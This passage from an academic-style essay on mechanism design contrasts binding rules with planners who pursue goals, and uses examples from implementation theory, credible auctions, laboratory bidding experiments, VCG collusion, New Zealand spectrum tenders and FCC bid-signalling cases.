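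There is always an equilibrium in which the participants say the same thing in every state. The planner learns nothing from them and ignores them, so none of them has a reason to say anything else. Baliga and colleagues prove that if these equilibria also had to give the right outcome, a planner could succeed only when a single outcome was right in every state. They therefore exclude any equilibrium that a participant could upset with a convincing objection. An objection is convincing if the speaker would gain from persuading the planner of it when it is true, but not when it is false.

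Suppose Alice and Bob tell the second official nothing useful, so she always orders coal. In state 1, Alice can say, "It is state 1, so order oil." The official should believe her, because Alice prefers oil to coal in state 1 but not in state 2. Bob could not convince the official by saying the same thing, because he prefers oil to coal in both states. In state 2, however, he can make a convincing case for gas.

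Baliga and colleagues use two examples in which two consumers trade two goods and the planner wants the allocation that a competitive market would reach. A third person is present but doesn't trade. Each of the two states has its own market allocation, and a planner who can't tell the states apart prefers a compromise between the two allocations.

In the first example, a binding rule implements the social choice function, but the planner does not. Suppose everyone always announces state 2. The planner learns nothing from this, so she chooses the compromise. If the true state is 1, consumer 1 would like to ask for the state 1 allocation. But he prefers that allocation to the compromise in both states, so the planner has no reason to believe him, and consumer 2 doesn't want to persuade her that the state is 1. The same problem arises in state 2, so the uninformative equilibrium remains.

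Maskin's general mechanism would break up this false agreement. Consumer 1 could ask for a third allocation, which he prefers to the state 2 allocation only if the true state is 1, and the outcome function would give it to him. But the planner would give it to him only if it were her best choice under some belief about the state.

In the second example, the market allocation is not monotonic, so no mechanism implements it in Nash equilibrium, but the planner still achieves it. When everyone says "state 1" in state 2, Maskin's mechanism delivers the state 1 allocation. No request can expose the lie, because anything a consumer prefers to that allocation in state 2 he also prefers to it in state 1. A planner who knows that the consumers always say "state 1" chooses the compromise instead. Consumer 1 prefers the state 2 allocation to the compromise only in state 2, so he can object convincingly.

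The planner is therefore weaker than the rule in one way and stronger in another. She can't use threats that she would be unwilling to carry out, but she can interpret a message according to how people are using it, whereas a rule assigns the same outcome to the same words however people use them. Changing the planner's payoffs doesn't always help her. Baliga and colleagues construct a case with four states in which a binding rule implements the function, but no planner could do so, whatever her payoffs, as long as the function selects the outcome she most prefers in each state.

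The "keeper" in Chakravorty, Corchón and Wilkie helps to separate these effects, because she refuses any outcome that the function never prescribes but does no strategic reasoning. Oil and gas alone can't distinguish the two states, so no table she was willing to run could implement the authority's function. Her refusal is therefore enough to cause the failure.

The problem is worse in the mechanism used to prove Maskin's general theorem. If the participants disagree widely, one of them may get everything and the rest nothing. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that a planner might dislike this outcome whatever she believed about the state, and would prefer to "tear up" the mechanism.

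The participants, like the planner, may want to set aside the outcome the mechanism prescribes. In an example that Maskin and Sjostrom take from Maskin and Moore (the names are added here), Ann always ranks three outcomes a, c, b. Ben ranks them c, a, b in state 1 and b, a, c in state 2. The goal is a in state 1 and b in state 2. Letting Ben choose between a and b would achieve this if his choice were final. But if he chooses b in state 1, he and Ann may agree to switch to c, which they both prefer. Since c is Ben's favourite in that state, he would choose b in order to get it. To prevent this, the mechanism has to bind the participants as well as the planner.

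### A planner who takes part in a binding mechanism

A planner who wants the goal can also take part in a mechanism without replacing it. Suppose three people share a cake of size 1. In state 1, each gets utility √x from a share of size x. In state 2, the first person gets 2√x and the others still get √x. A utilitarian planner wants to maximize total utility, so she wants equal shares in state 1 and shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 in state 2.

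No ordinary mechanism can implement this function. Doubling someone's utility doesn't change how she ranks any two shares, or even any two gambles over shares. All three people therefore have the same incentives in both states, so any such mechanism has the same equilibria in both.

Baliga and Sjöström (1999), in *Interactive Implementation*, overcome this obstacle by giving the planner a message of her own. While the participants announce the state, the planner simultaneously announces what strategies she thinks they are using. She might report that they are telling the truth, that they have swapped the names of the two states, or that they always say "state 1". In equilibrium, every player correctly anticipates the others' strategies, and this includes the planner once she is a player. She could not have written this knowledge into the rules, because until she wrote them there was no game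 and so no equilibrium.

If the participants swap the names of the two states, the planner reports the swap and the mechanism corrects for it. If they always say "state 1", she learns nothing and would prefer a compromise. With equally likely states, the first person's average utility is 1.5√x, so the best shares are about 0.53, 0.235 and 0.235. The planner can get this compromise by reporting that the messages are uninformative and naming a higher number than anyone else. But her report also opens a contest in which whoever names the highest number gets whatever he asks for. Each participant would ask for the whole cake, and because there is always a higher number to name, the contest has no stable result. The uninformative messages therefore can't be part of an equilibrium.

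This works because the planner has a reason to expose uninformative messages. If equal shares were also her best compromise, she would be content to let everyone say "state 1". Baliga and Sjöström give such a case, in which one person's utility is multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The average is 2, so the best compromise is what the planner wants when the multiplier is 2, and she can't implement the utilitarian function. A slight change in the probabilities removes the coincidence. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a utilitarian planner succeeds for almost all probabilities if the best allocation always gives everyone some of every good. A planner who wants to help whoever is worst off can fail over a range of probabilities.

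Adding a player who wants the goal therefore makes a difference. Maskin and Sjöström explain that an ordinary mechanism can respond to a change of state only if the change affects some participant's preferences over outcomes. The first person's stronger taste for cake affects only the planner's preferences, so it can affect the result only if she is a player. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a judge could play this role in a contract dispute. Money that one party has already spent doesn't change what either party now prefers, but a judge who cares about fairness may think it should affect the settlement.

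Even here, the planner needs a binding rule. Baliga and Sjöström assume that she has irrevocably committed herself to the outcome function, including the contest for the whole cake. In state 1, giving everything to one person would yield a total utility of 1, compared with about 1.73 from equal shares, so a utilitarian would stop the mechanism at that point if she could.

### A seller who can change her price

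Revenue is simpler to compare, since we can calculate what each seller earns. Suppose a seller has one item, which she has no use for, and one possible buyer, whose value for it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. There are two periods, and both parties value a gain in the second half as much as the same gain in the first.

If the seller can commit to charging 1/2 in both periods, the buyer gains nothing by waiting. He buys at once if his value is above 1/2, and the seller earns 0.25 on average, which is the same as in a single sale and the most she can earn under any mechanism.

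If she can't bind herself, an unsold item is a temptation. Had the buyer been sure that the price would stay at 1/2, his refusal would show that his value is lower, and the seller would then want to charge 1/4. But he can foresee the cut, so he may wait even if his value is above 1/2. Let p be the first price, and suppose he buys at once if his value is above t. In the second period the seller knows that his value is between 0 and t, so she charges t/2. A buyer whose value is exactly t must be indifferent between buying now and waiting:

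t − p = ½(t − t/2), so p = ¾t.

Her expected revenue, counting the second period at half, is

¾t(1 − t) + ½ × (t/2) × (t/2) = ¾t − ⅝t².

This is highest at t = 0.6, where the prices are 0.45 and 0.30:

| | Seller bound to 1/2 | Seller who re-optimises |
|---|---|---|
| First price | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Second price | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Values at which the buyer buys at once | above 0.5 | above 0.6 |
| Values at which he buys later | none | 0.3 to 0.6 |
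| Seller's expected revenue | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Buyer's expected gain | 0.125 | 0.1625 |

At each step, the second seller chooses the price that will earn her the most from then on, yet she ends up with 10% less than a seller who never reconsiders. She also sells more often, and the buyer benefits.

Vasiliki Skreta showed in 2006 that a seller in this position can do no better than post a price in each period, if she sees everything the buyer tells the mechanism. Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, instead let the seller choose how much she learns. She might ration the item in the first period, so that even a buyer who values it highly sometimes has to wait. If the item then remains unsold, she can't conclude that his value is low, so she has less reason to cut the price, which partly makes up for her inability to commit. For uniform values, Doval and Skreta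 find that such rationing raises revenue only when the second period counts almost as much as the first. At a discount factor of 1/2, posted prices remain the best of the schemes they compare.

The seller has to manage the incentives of two agents, the buyer and her own future self. *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* (Doval and Skreta, 2020) models a sale with no final period and a buyer with one of two possible values. The seller's problem becomes a game among her successive selves, each with a different belief about the buyer. The best mechanism is again a posted price, but the price changes as her beliefs do. A similar result holds with several bidders. According to *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026), Skreta showed in 2015 that an auctioneer who re-optimises sells to the bidder with the highest positive virtual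 value, calculated from her updated beliefs. She can't justify keeping an unsold item by what Myerson's reserve would earn in other states.

### When an auctioneer gains by cheating

The seller who cuts her price breaks no promise, but an auctioneer who has announced rules may be able to break them without anyone noticing. In a second-price auction, she sees all the bids before she names the price, and the winner usually can't check the second-highest bid. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) cites an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower.

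Akbarpour and Li assume the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately. They call a departure from the rules *safe* if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, meaning that some values of the other bidders would have produced it under the rules. For example, a bidder who bids 100 and pays 99 can't rule out that somebody else bid 99. An auction is *credible* if the auctioneer never does better with a safe departure than by following the rules.

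The second-price auction is not credible if the auctioneer wants revenue. The first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what he bid and would notice a higher charge. The ascending auction is also credible with the optimal reserve. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the reserve is 1/2, and the second-to-last bidder drops out at 0.7. If the auctioneer follows the rules, she sells for 0.7. She could invent a rival and push the price to 0.8, but the remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.7 and 1, so he would stay in with probability 2/3. Her expected revenue would fall to about 0.53. In a second-price auction, she would see his bid of, say, 0.9 and could charge him 0.9 at no risk.

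The reserve is essential to this argument. In an ascending auction without one, suppose the second-last bidder drops out at 0.2. The auctioneer can sell for 0.2, or invent a rival and push the price to 0.5. The remaining bidder would accept 0.5 with probability 0.625, so inventing a rival raises her expected revenue to about 0.31. An auctioneer who wants revenue will therefore follow the rules of the version with a reserve, which is designed for revenue, but not those of the version without one, which is designed for efficiency.

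Akbarpour and Li prove that an optimal auction in which only the winner pays can have at most two of three properties: bidders submit a single sealed message, honest bidding is a dominant strategy, and the auction is credible. The second-price auction is not credible, honest bidding is not a dominant strategy in the first-price auction, and the ascending auction does not use single sealed messages. The theorem assumes that the bidders' values are independent draws from the same regular distribution.

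Cheating by the seller doesn't necessarily reduce revenue, even when bidders expect it. If everyone knows that the winner of a second-price auction will pay his full bid, bidders will bid as they would in a first-price auction. By the revenue equivalence theorem, the seller then earns the same on average as an honest seller with the same reserve. But the bidders lose the simplicity of Vickrey's rule.

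A seller's inability to commit does more harm when she has a private cost, such as the value of a house to its owner. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives an example with two bidders, whose values are 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a seller whose cost is either 0 or 0.7. In the optimal first-price auction, a seller with no cost sets a reserve of 1, and a bidder with a value of 2 bids 5/3. A seller with a cost of 0.7 sets a reserve of 2. Suppose a seller with no cost gets a bid of 5/3 from the first bidder. If she follows the rules, she earns 5/3, or about 1.67, whatever the second bidder does. But she can tell the second bidder that the reserve is 2. Half the time he pays 2, and otherwise she still has the first bid, so she earns about 1.83 on average.

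The first bidder would anticipate this trick and bid less, which lowers the seller's profit. Banchio and colleagues prove that if bidders' values and the seller's cost can be anything between 0 and 1, no optimal auction with a single round of sealed messages is credible, but the ascending auction still is. The seller can also make the first-price auction credible by announcing her reserve publicly, so that she can't quote different reserves to different bidders.

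### Sellers who were free to break the rules

In theory, a seller who wants revenue and can safely overcharge will take the winner's whole bid. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (Dianat and Freer, 2023) tested this with paid volunteers at the University of East Anglia. Each auction had two buyers and one seller, who kept the revenue. Each buyer's value was drawn at random from 0 to 100. Participants played ten rounds in fixed roles, with new anonymous partners each time so that sellers could not build a reputation.

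In one version, a binding second-price rule determined the result. In another, the instructions gave the second-price rule, but the seller saw both bids and could choose either buyer as the winner and any price up to that buyer's bid. A third version was an ordinary first-price auction. The main experiment had 285 participants, and Dianat and Freer estimated how much buyers bid for each unit of value:

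| Auction | Predicted bid per unit of value | Observed bid per unit of value |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Second-price, seller free to choose | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Second-price, binding rule | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Buyers in the first-price auction bid well above the prediction, as is common in such experiments, so their actual bids are a better benchmark than the predicted ones. When sellers were free to choose, buyers bid about a third of the way from the observed first-price level to the level under a binding rule. They seem to have expected some overcharging, but not the maximum. Sellers did often charge more than the second bid, but typically less than they could have.

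Dianat and Freer suspected that sellers disliked breaking a rule. They ran another version with 72 participants, in which sellers had the same freedom but the instructions gave no auction rules to break. Buyers and sellers behaved more like the theory predicts for a first-price auction. This supports their explanation, though the stakes were small (average earnings were about £19) and professional auctioneers may mind breaking rules less.

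### Agents who bind themselves

These replacements fairly strongly support the claim that applying a rule differs from pursuing its goal. Maskin's table assigns coal to a cell where the first official would order oil or gas. A seller bound to a price of 1/2 keeps an unsold item that she could still sell for less. In both cases, following the rule doesn't serve the goal at that point, and a person who chose each outcome for the sake of the goal would depart from the rule.

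VCG is an exception. Suppose an auctioneer cares only about efficiency and believes the bids. She will choose the allocation with the highest total reported value, just as the rule does, and she has no reason to alter the payments. Bidders can therefore go on reporting honestly, and nothing changes when she takes the rule's place. The conflict between rule and goal thus depends on the mechanism, so it can't be the general reason for denying that rules have goals. This still doesn't show that VCG pursues efficiency, since a clerk who doesn't care about efficiency could produce the same results.

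A defender of the rule can also reply that rational agents bind themselves. Suppose the seller in the two-period example deposits a large sum with a friend, who may keep it if she ever charges less than 1/2. When the item doesn't sell, she doesn't lower the price. She is still pursuing revenue, because she made the deposit to earn 0.25 instead of 0.225. An energy official could bind herself to order coal in certain cases, because the prospect of coal gets her oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. In both examples, the agent chooses a whole plan because it serves her goal, including steps that would look like mistakes on their own.

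Baliga and colleagues similarly suggest that a planner who can't commit to an outcome function may still be able to commit to a "constitution" that limits what she may choose, and that this can make her better off. In the two-period sale, a minimum price of 1/2 is enough for the seller to earn the full 0.25, even though she can still set any price at or above that minimum in each period.

So an agent may pursue a goal through a mechanism even if the mechanism is binding. But this reply relies on an agent who compares plans. The seller chose a minimum of 1/2 because she expected it to earn more than the alternatives, and if she had thought that the buyer's value was uniform between 0 and 2, she would have chosen 1. A printed price tag of 1/2 has the same effect on the buyer, but the tag is only one of the plans that the seller compared. Likewise, an outcome function is only one of the plans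 that the designer compares.

Dianat and Freer's experiment separates the rule from the goal in a different way. The sellers had made no binding commitment, and because they met new partners in every round, they could not expect restraint to earn them more later. When they charged less than the winner's full bid, they gave up some revenue to stay closer to the announced rule.

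## What happens when participants do not play the equilibrium

Bidders can spoil an auction's results without breaking any of its rules. They may misunderstand the rules, or agree among themselves to bid in a way the designer did not expect. On List and Pettit's account, a goal is a condition whose failure prompts corrective action. This section therefore examines auctions that went wrong, to see what the rule did and who, if anyone, corrected the result.

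### Losing bidders who join forces

Suppose a seller uses VCG to sell two items. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10 and has no use for one item alone. Bidders 2 and 3 want one item each and value it at 4. If all three report honestly, bidder 1 wins both items and pays 8. But bidders 2 and 3 can do better by exaggerating together:

| Reports of bidders 1, 2 and 3 | Winners | Payments | Total reported value | Total true value |
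|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 4 | Bidder 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 10, 10, 4 | Bidders 2 and 3 | 6 and 0 | 14 | 8 |
| 10, 10, 10 | Bidders 2 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 20 | 8 |

When both report 10, each one's exaggeration reduces the other's payment to zero. Bidder 2 pays nothing because the others' total reported value is 10 with her, all of it from bidder 3, and would be no higher without her. The seller gets no money, and the items go to people who value them at a total of 8, when another allocation would have been worth 10. The outcome function still chooses the allocation with the highest reported value, which is 20.

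Ausubel and Milgrom use an example of this kind to show that bidders who would lose a VCG auction if everyone reported honestly can profit by lying together. The agreement needs no enforcement. If bidder 3 went back to reporting 4, she would gain nothing, and bidder 2 would have to pay 6 for an item worth 4 to her. Bidder 1 could win only by reporting more than 20, and she would then pay 20 for items worth 10 to her. The three reports are therefore a Nash equilibrium, though not the one the designer wanted. A single buyer who values one item at 4 and the pair at 8 could do the same alone by registering under two names.

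The trick works because bidder 1 wants only the pair. If she valued each item at 5 separately, bidders 2 and 3 would each pay 5 after reporting 10, and both would lose money. Ausubel and Milgrom show that losing bidders can't profit this way if every bidder treats the items as substitutes. If even one bidder doesn't, there are values for the other bidders that let losing bidders profit this way.

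Bidders can also collude by bidding too little. At the painting sale, the bidder with a value of 90 might pay the one with a value of 70 to bid nothing, which would lower the price from 70 to 40. According to *Bidder collusion* (2006), a cartel that can't control its members' bids can still eliminate all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction. In the second-price painting sale, the second bidder could cheat only by outbidding a rival who bids 90, and she would then pay 90 for a painting she values at 70. In a first-price auction, the first bidder would have to bid just above 40 to benefit from the deal, and the second could then cheat by bidding 50. Under the second-price rule, the painting still goes to the bidder who values it most, so this collusion hurts a seller who wants revenue but not one who wants efficiency.

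VCG tolerates some collusion even when efficiency is the aim. In the auctions that *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) studies, colluders bid either their true value or zero, never win more items than they would have by bidding honestly, and do substantial damage only when the coalition is large. But *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) points out that no mechanism can prevent all the sellers in a procurement auction from inflating their prices at once.

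### Mistakes in the laboratory

People also depart from a dominant strategy when they have nobody to collude with. In 1987, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin had volunteers bid for an item, each knowing privately what it was worth to them. In sealed-bid second-price auctions, prices averaged about 11% above what honest bids would have produced. In ascending auctions, where the equivalent strategy is to stay in until the price reaches one's value, prices soon settled close to the level expected from honest bidding. Later experiments have repeatedly found overbidding in the sealed-bid auctions.

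Bidders learn little from experience here because overbidding seldom loses them money. Suppose a bidder has a value of 50 and one honest rival, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. If she bids 55, the extra 5 changes the result only when the rival bids between 50 and 55. This happens one time in twenty, and she then loses 2.5 on average. Her expected loss from overbidding is 0.125 per auction, compared with an expected gain of 12.5 from bidding honestly.

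Most small mistakes of this kind also do little harm to the efficient allocation the seller hopes for, although the auction does not detect them. If everyone bids 10% too much, the same person wins. If only one of two bidders does so, and values are uniformly distributed, the expected value of the allocation falls by about 0.2%.

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li offered an explanation for why the ascending format works better. He calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, wherever a participant might first depart from it, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. Suppose a bidder values the painting at 90, and the price in an ascending auction has reached 50. Quitting now gains her nothing, and staying in until 90 can't leave her worse off. In a sealed-bid auction, the worst result of bidding 90 is winning nothing, while the best result of bidding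 95 is winning the painting for a very low price. To see that 90 is still the better bid, she has to compare the two against each possible set of rival bids.

Li tested the idea on 144 participants in groups of four. Bids were closer to the dominant strategy in the ascending auction. The contrast was sharper in a task without bidding, in which group members received money prizes in a fixed order of priority. When they submitted ranked lists of the prizes, 36% of games failed to end in the outcome that honest lists would have produced, compared with 7% when they took turns choosing a prize.

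A later replication of the auction experiment added three formats between the sealed bid and the full ascending auction. Participants made fewer mistakes when they saw a price clock after submitting a bid, and learning when rivals dropped out also helped. But bidding on the moving clock made no significant difference, although Li's theory identifies this as the step that should help. The format clearly affects how many mistakes people make, but the reason is less certain.

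Similar mistakes occur when much more is at stake. Many admissions systems use *deferred acceptance*, in which applicants rank places and a computer assigns them provisionally, so that an applicant can lose a place to someone better qualified. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for the applicants. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied admissions to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel, where applicants could rank the same place separately with and without a scholarship. Among applicants whose lists could be checked for mistakes, about a fifth ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one, although the scholarship came with no conditions. Weaker applicants did this more often, perhaps because they thought that asking for money would hurt their chances.

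The computer matched these applicants according to the lists they submitted. Programmers could add a step that moves the funded place above the unfunded one, but first someone would have to look at the lists and decide the applicants had made a mistake. In Li's experiment, too, somebody outside the mechanism had to notice the errors and try another format.

### New Zealand's second-price tenders

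A 1989 law allowed New Zealand's government to sell rights to radio spectrum. Its early tenders used the second-price rule and had no reserve price. McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World* reproduces two results that John McMillan published in 1994. In one sale, the highest bid was NZ$100,000 and the second-highest was NZ$6. In another, they were NZ$7 million and NZ$5,000.

The official record, Radio Spectrum Management's *Tender 2 results*, lists a nationwide cellular band that a Telecom company bought for exactly NZ$5,000. Two others in the same tender sold for about NZ$11.2 million and NZ$25.2 million.

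It isn't clear that anyone departed from equilibrium in the NZ$5,000 sale. If the winner valued the band at NZ$7 million and nobody else who bid valued it at more than NZ$5,000, honest bids would have produced this price, and the band would have gone to the bidder who valued it most. In that case, the rule's only failure was that it raised little money, which Vickrey had not designed it to do.

The smaller lots raise more doubts about efficiency. Fourteen television channels broadcast from the same hill near Queenstown sold for between NZ$52 and NZ$1,576. A broadcaster that wanted one channel could not safely bid its full value on each, because it might have won all fourteen. If it had bid on only one, it might have picked a channel with strong competition while a similar one sold cheaply. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in a single second-price auction, but not in fourteen separate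 auctions for substitutes. In a VCG auction, broadcasters could have bid for "any one channel".

The tender's outcome function assigned the cellular band to the highest bidder for NZ$5,000, and the same bids would always have produced the same result. Changes came from outside the mechanism. After court action, the government put the band up for sale again in 1993, and Telecom Australia bought it for NZ$13 million, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *Tender 5 Results*. From 1996, according to the agency's *About spectrum auctions*, officials sold spectrum in ascending auctions with all the lots open at once. Bidders could see the price of every lot and try for combinations.

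These corrections don't prove that the original goal was revenue. A court can reopen a sale for reasons unrelated to its price, and the ascending format also helps bidders sort themselves among similar lots. The NZ$5,000 price was not typical, and Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, disputes that the government sold its cellular spectrum cheaply. After adjusting for demographic differences, Crandall found that New Zealand's prices were very similar to those in American auctions for comparable licences.

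### Coded bids in American auctions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American airwaves, has sold licences since 1994 in auctions that resemble New Zealand's later format. Companies bid in rounds, all licences stay open until a round brings no new bids, and winners pay what they bid. In the auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name after each round. Companies could bid any whole number of dollars above a minimum.

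*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how US West used these rules to warn off a rival, McLeod. Both wanted the licence for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. In round 59, US West bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, a licence McLeod had held since round 24 at $287,000. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to get it back. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, US West bid $62,378 for another licence McLeod held. McLeod then left Rochester to US West.

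Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids and identified 37 such episodes, with or without code numbers. In 19 of them, the company that retaliated won the licence it wanted. They stress that the evidence is circumstantial, and the direct effect on prices was small. They estimate that the government lost between $12 million and $18 million on the licences involved, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion.

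The threat of retaliation may have kept prices down where nobody had to carry it out. Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum. On two of the three blocks of licences, they paid $2.52 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. Adjusting for differences between markets and for one unusually generous bidder narrows the gap to about $3.06 versus $4.41. On the third block, which attracted more competition, the two groups paid nearly the same before adjustment.

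The signallers may have been playing an equilibrium. Cramton and Schwartz use an example with two identical items and two bidders, each of whom values a second item as much as the first. Their values per item are uniform between 0 and 100, and the price rises from zero until they want only two items in total. A bidder with a value of 80 can settle for one item immediately and gain 80. If she tries for both, she outlasts her rival four times in five and then gains 80 on average, so her expected gain is 64. Both bidders therefore do better by taking one item each at a price of zero. If their values are 80 and 60, this split produces a total value of 140, instead of the 160 from giving both items to the bidder who values them more.

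Bidders who want to divide a market with hundreds of different licences also have to settle who gets which, and the code numbers helped them do so. The auction software treated $313,378 like any other valid bid. It made US West the leading bidder for Waterloo and published the figure, which delivered the message to McLeod.

A losing bidder, High Plains Wireless, started the correction. It had been competing with Mercury PCS for Lubbock, Texas, when Mercury began using coded bids against it. In March 1997, High Plains asked the FCC to deny Mercury 32 licences. The FCC fined Mercury $650,000. RCR Wireless News' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case* reports that Mercury defended the numbers in its bids as "gamesmanship". RCR Wireless News' *Carriers Say DOJ Consent Decrees Overpublicized Lawsuit Filings* reports that the FCC later withdrew the fine because its rules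 had not clearly banned the practice. The FCC also referred the matter to the Justice Department, which sued Mercury and two other firms in November 1998. The firms settled without admitting or denying guilt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Settles PCS Bid-Rigging Cases* (1998).

The FCC also replaced typed bids with a short menu of amounts, so that companies could no longer choose the last digits, and limited how often they could withdraw a bid (Bajari and Yeo 2008, *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*). Cramton and Schwartz had warned that companies could retaliate without codes, and in 2006 T-Mobile appears to have done so. After Cavalier Wireless bid for Hawaii, which T-Mobile had been winning, T-Mobile took back Hawaii and in the same round made its only bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was ahead. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia and never bid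 for Hawaii again.

In its 2008 auction, the FCC began withholding bidders' identities until the bidding was over. Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions held between 1995 and 2008 and concluded that the rule changes probably made tacit collusion harder. They caution that the licences and the industry had changed as well.

### Robust implementation

Designers can also try to anticipate departures from equilibrium. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris have developed a theory of when a mechanism gives the right outcome whatever the participants believe about one another, called *robust implementation*. Myerson's auction with side bets, for example, is not robust in this sense.

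One of their examples concerns a public good, such as a park. Suppose two neighbours each have a private signal, θ₁ or θ₂, between 0 and 1. The benefit of a larger park to each neighbour depends on her own signal plus γ times the other's. The city asks for both signals, and it sets the size of the park and the payments so that honesty is best for each if the other is honest. Neighbour 1's best report is then

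r₁ = θ₁ + γ × (the amount by which she expects neighbour 2 to understate θ₂).

If γ is 1/2, neighbour 1 makes up for half of the misreport she expects from neighbour 2. Neighbour 2 can misreport by at most 1, so neighbour 1 has no reason to misreport by more than 1/2. Neighbour 2 can work this out, so he has no reason to misreport by more than 1/4. The limit keeps halving until only honest reports remain. If γ is 1, the limit never shrinks. One neighbour can then understate by 0.3 because she expects the other to overstate by 0.3, and he can overstate because he expects her to understate. With n participants, this kind of mechanism is robust if γ(n − 1) is less than 1, meaning that nobody's benefit depends too heavily on what the others know.

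γ is zero at the painting sale because each bidder cares only about her own value. The ordinary second-price rule still isn't fully robust, because a bidder can sometimes misstate her value without lowering her payoff. That is why the bidder with a value of 40 could bid 200 and win in equilibrium while the others bid zero.

A small random element solves the problem, and Bergemann and Morris use a similar device. Suppose that in one sale out of a hundred, the auctioneer ignores the usual rule, picks a bidder at random, and draws a price between 0 and 200. She sells the painting to that bidder at that price if the bid is higher. A bidder who bids 200 now risks paying far more than 40, and one who bids zero might miss a bargain. Honest bidding becomes strictly better than any alternative, so the bad equilibrium disappears. The drawback is that the painting occasionally goes to the wrong person,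 or to nobody.

The same device would give bidders 2 and 3 in the VCG example a reason to break their agreement, since each would do slightly better by reporting 4 while the other reported 10. Two bidders who trusted each other could still carry it out. Robust implementation protects a mechanism against beliefs the designer did not expect, but it still assumes that each participant acts alone and works out her best report. Li's participants who ranked money prizes in the wrong order did not work out their best reports.

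### Tolerance and correction

A defender of the rule can point out that every agent fails under some conditions. A sheepdog may lose its flock in thick fog, but we would still say it was trying to keep the sheep together. By the same reasoning, a few failures caused by overbidding or collusion shouldn't automatically lead us to conclude that an auction isn't pursuing its goal.

Some mechanisms also withstand departures from equilibrium much better than others. In Maskin's energy table, Alice's best move can change if she expects Bob to make a mistake. In a second-price auction, however, an independent bidder never has a reason to change her bid because another bidder makes a mistake. This robustness is part of what Pettit's resilience test requires, and a designer who wants efficiency has good reason to value it.

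But a mechanism that tolerates deviations can protect a wrong outcome as well as a right one. In Palfrey's agreement mechanism, no lone dissenter can change the outcome, so agreement on a false report is as stable as agreement on an honest one. By contrast, a dog herding sheep to a particular field would move them if they were together in the wrong one.

Correction depends on comparing the result with what somebody wanted. The FCC received thousands of bids that raised a rival's costs, and most were ordinary competition. Its officials changed the rules because they judged that some bids served another purpose. They could also respond to a tactic the auction's designers had not foreseen. Robustness built in beforehand covers only the departures a designer has allowed for.

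The corrections don't all seem to have been aimed at the designer's goal, though. High Plains wanted its rival to lose licences, and the New Zealand court may have had no interest in auction design. This fits Hurwicz's view that people often uphold rules for reasons of their own. The evidence that the corrections came from outside the rule is stronger than the evidence that the goal belonged to any single party.

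The FCC chose a safeguard before its 2006 spectrum auction and made a correction afterwards. Officials had considered hiding bidders' identities but announced that they would publish them if there was enough competition. Their test required the amount of spectrum that companies had qualified to bid for to be at least 3 times the amount on sale. The ratio was 3.04, so they published the identities, and T-Mobile could then see whom to retaliate against. The safeguard had worked as written, but it had no provision for responding to the retaliation. For the next large auction, officials set the test aside and hid the names.
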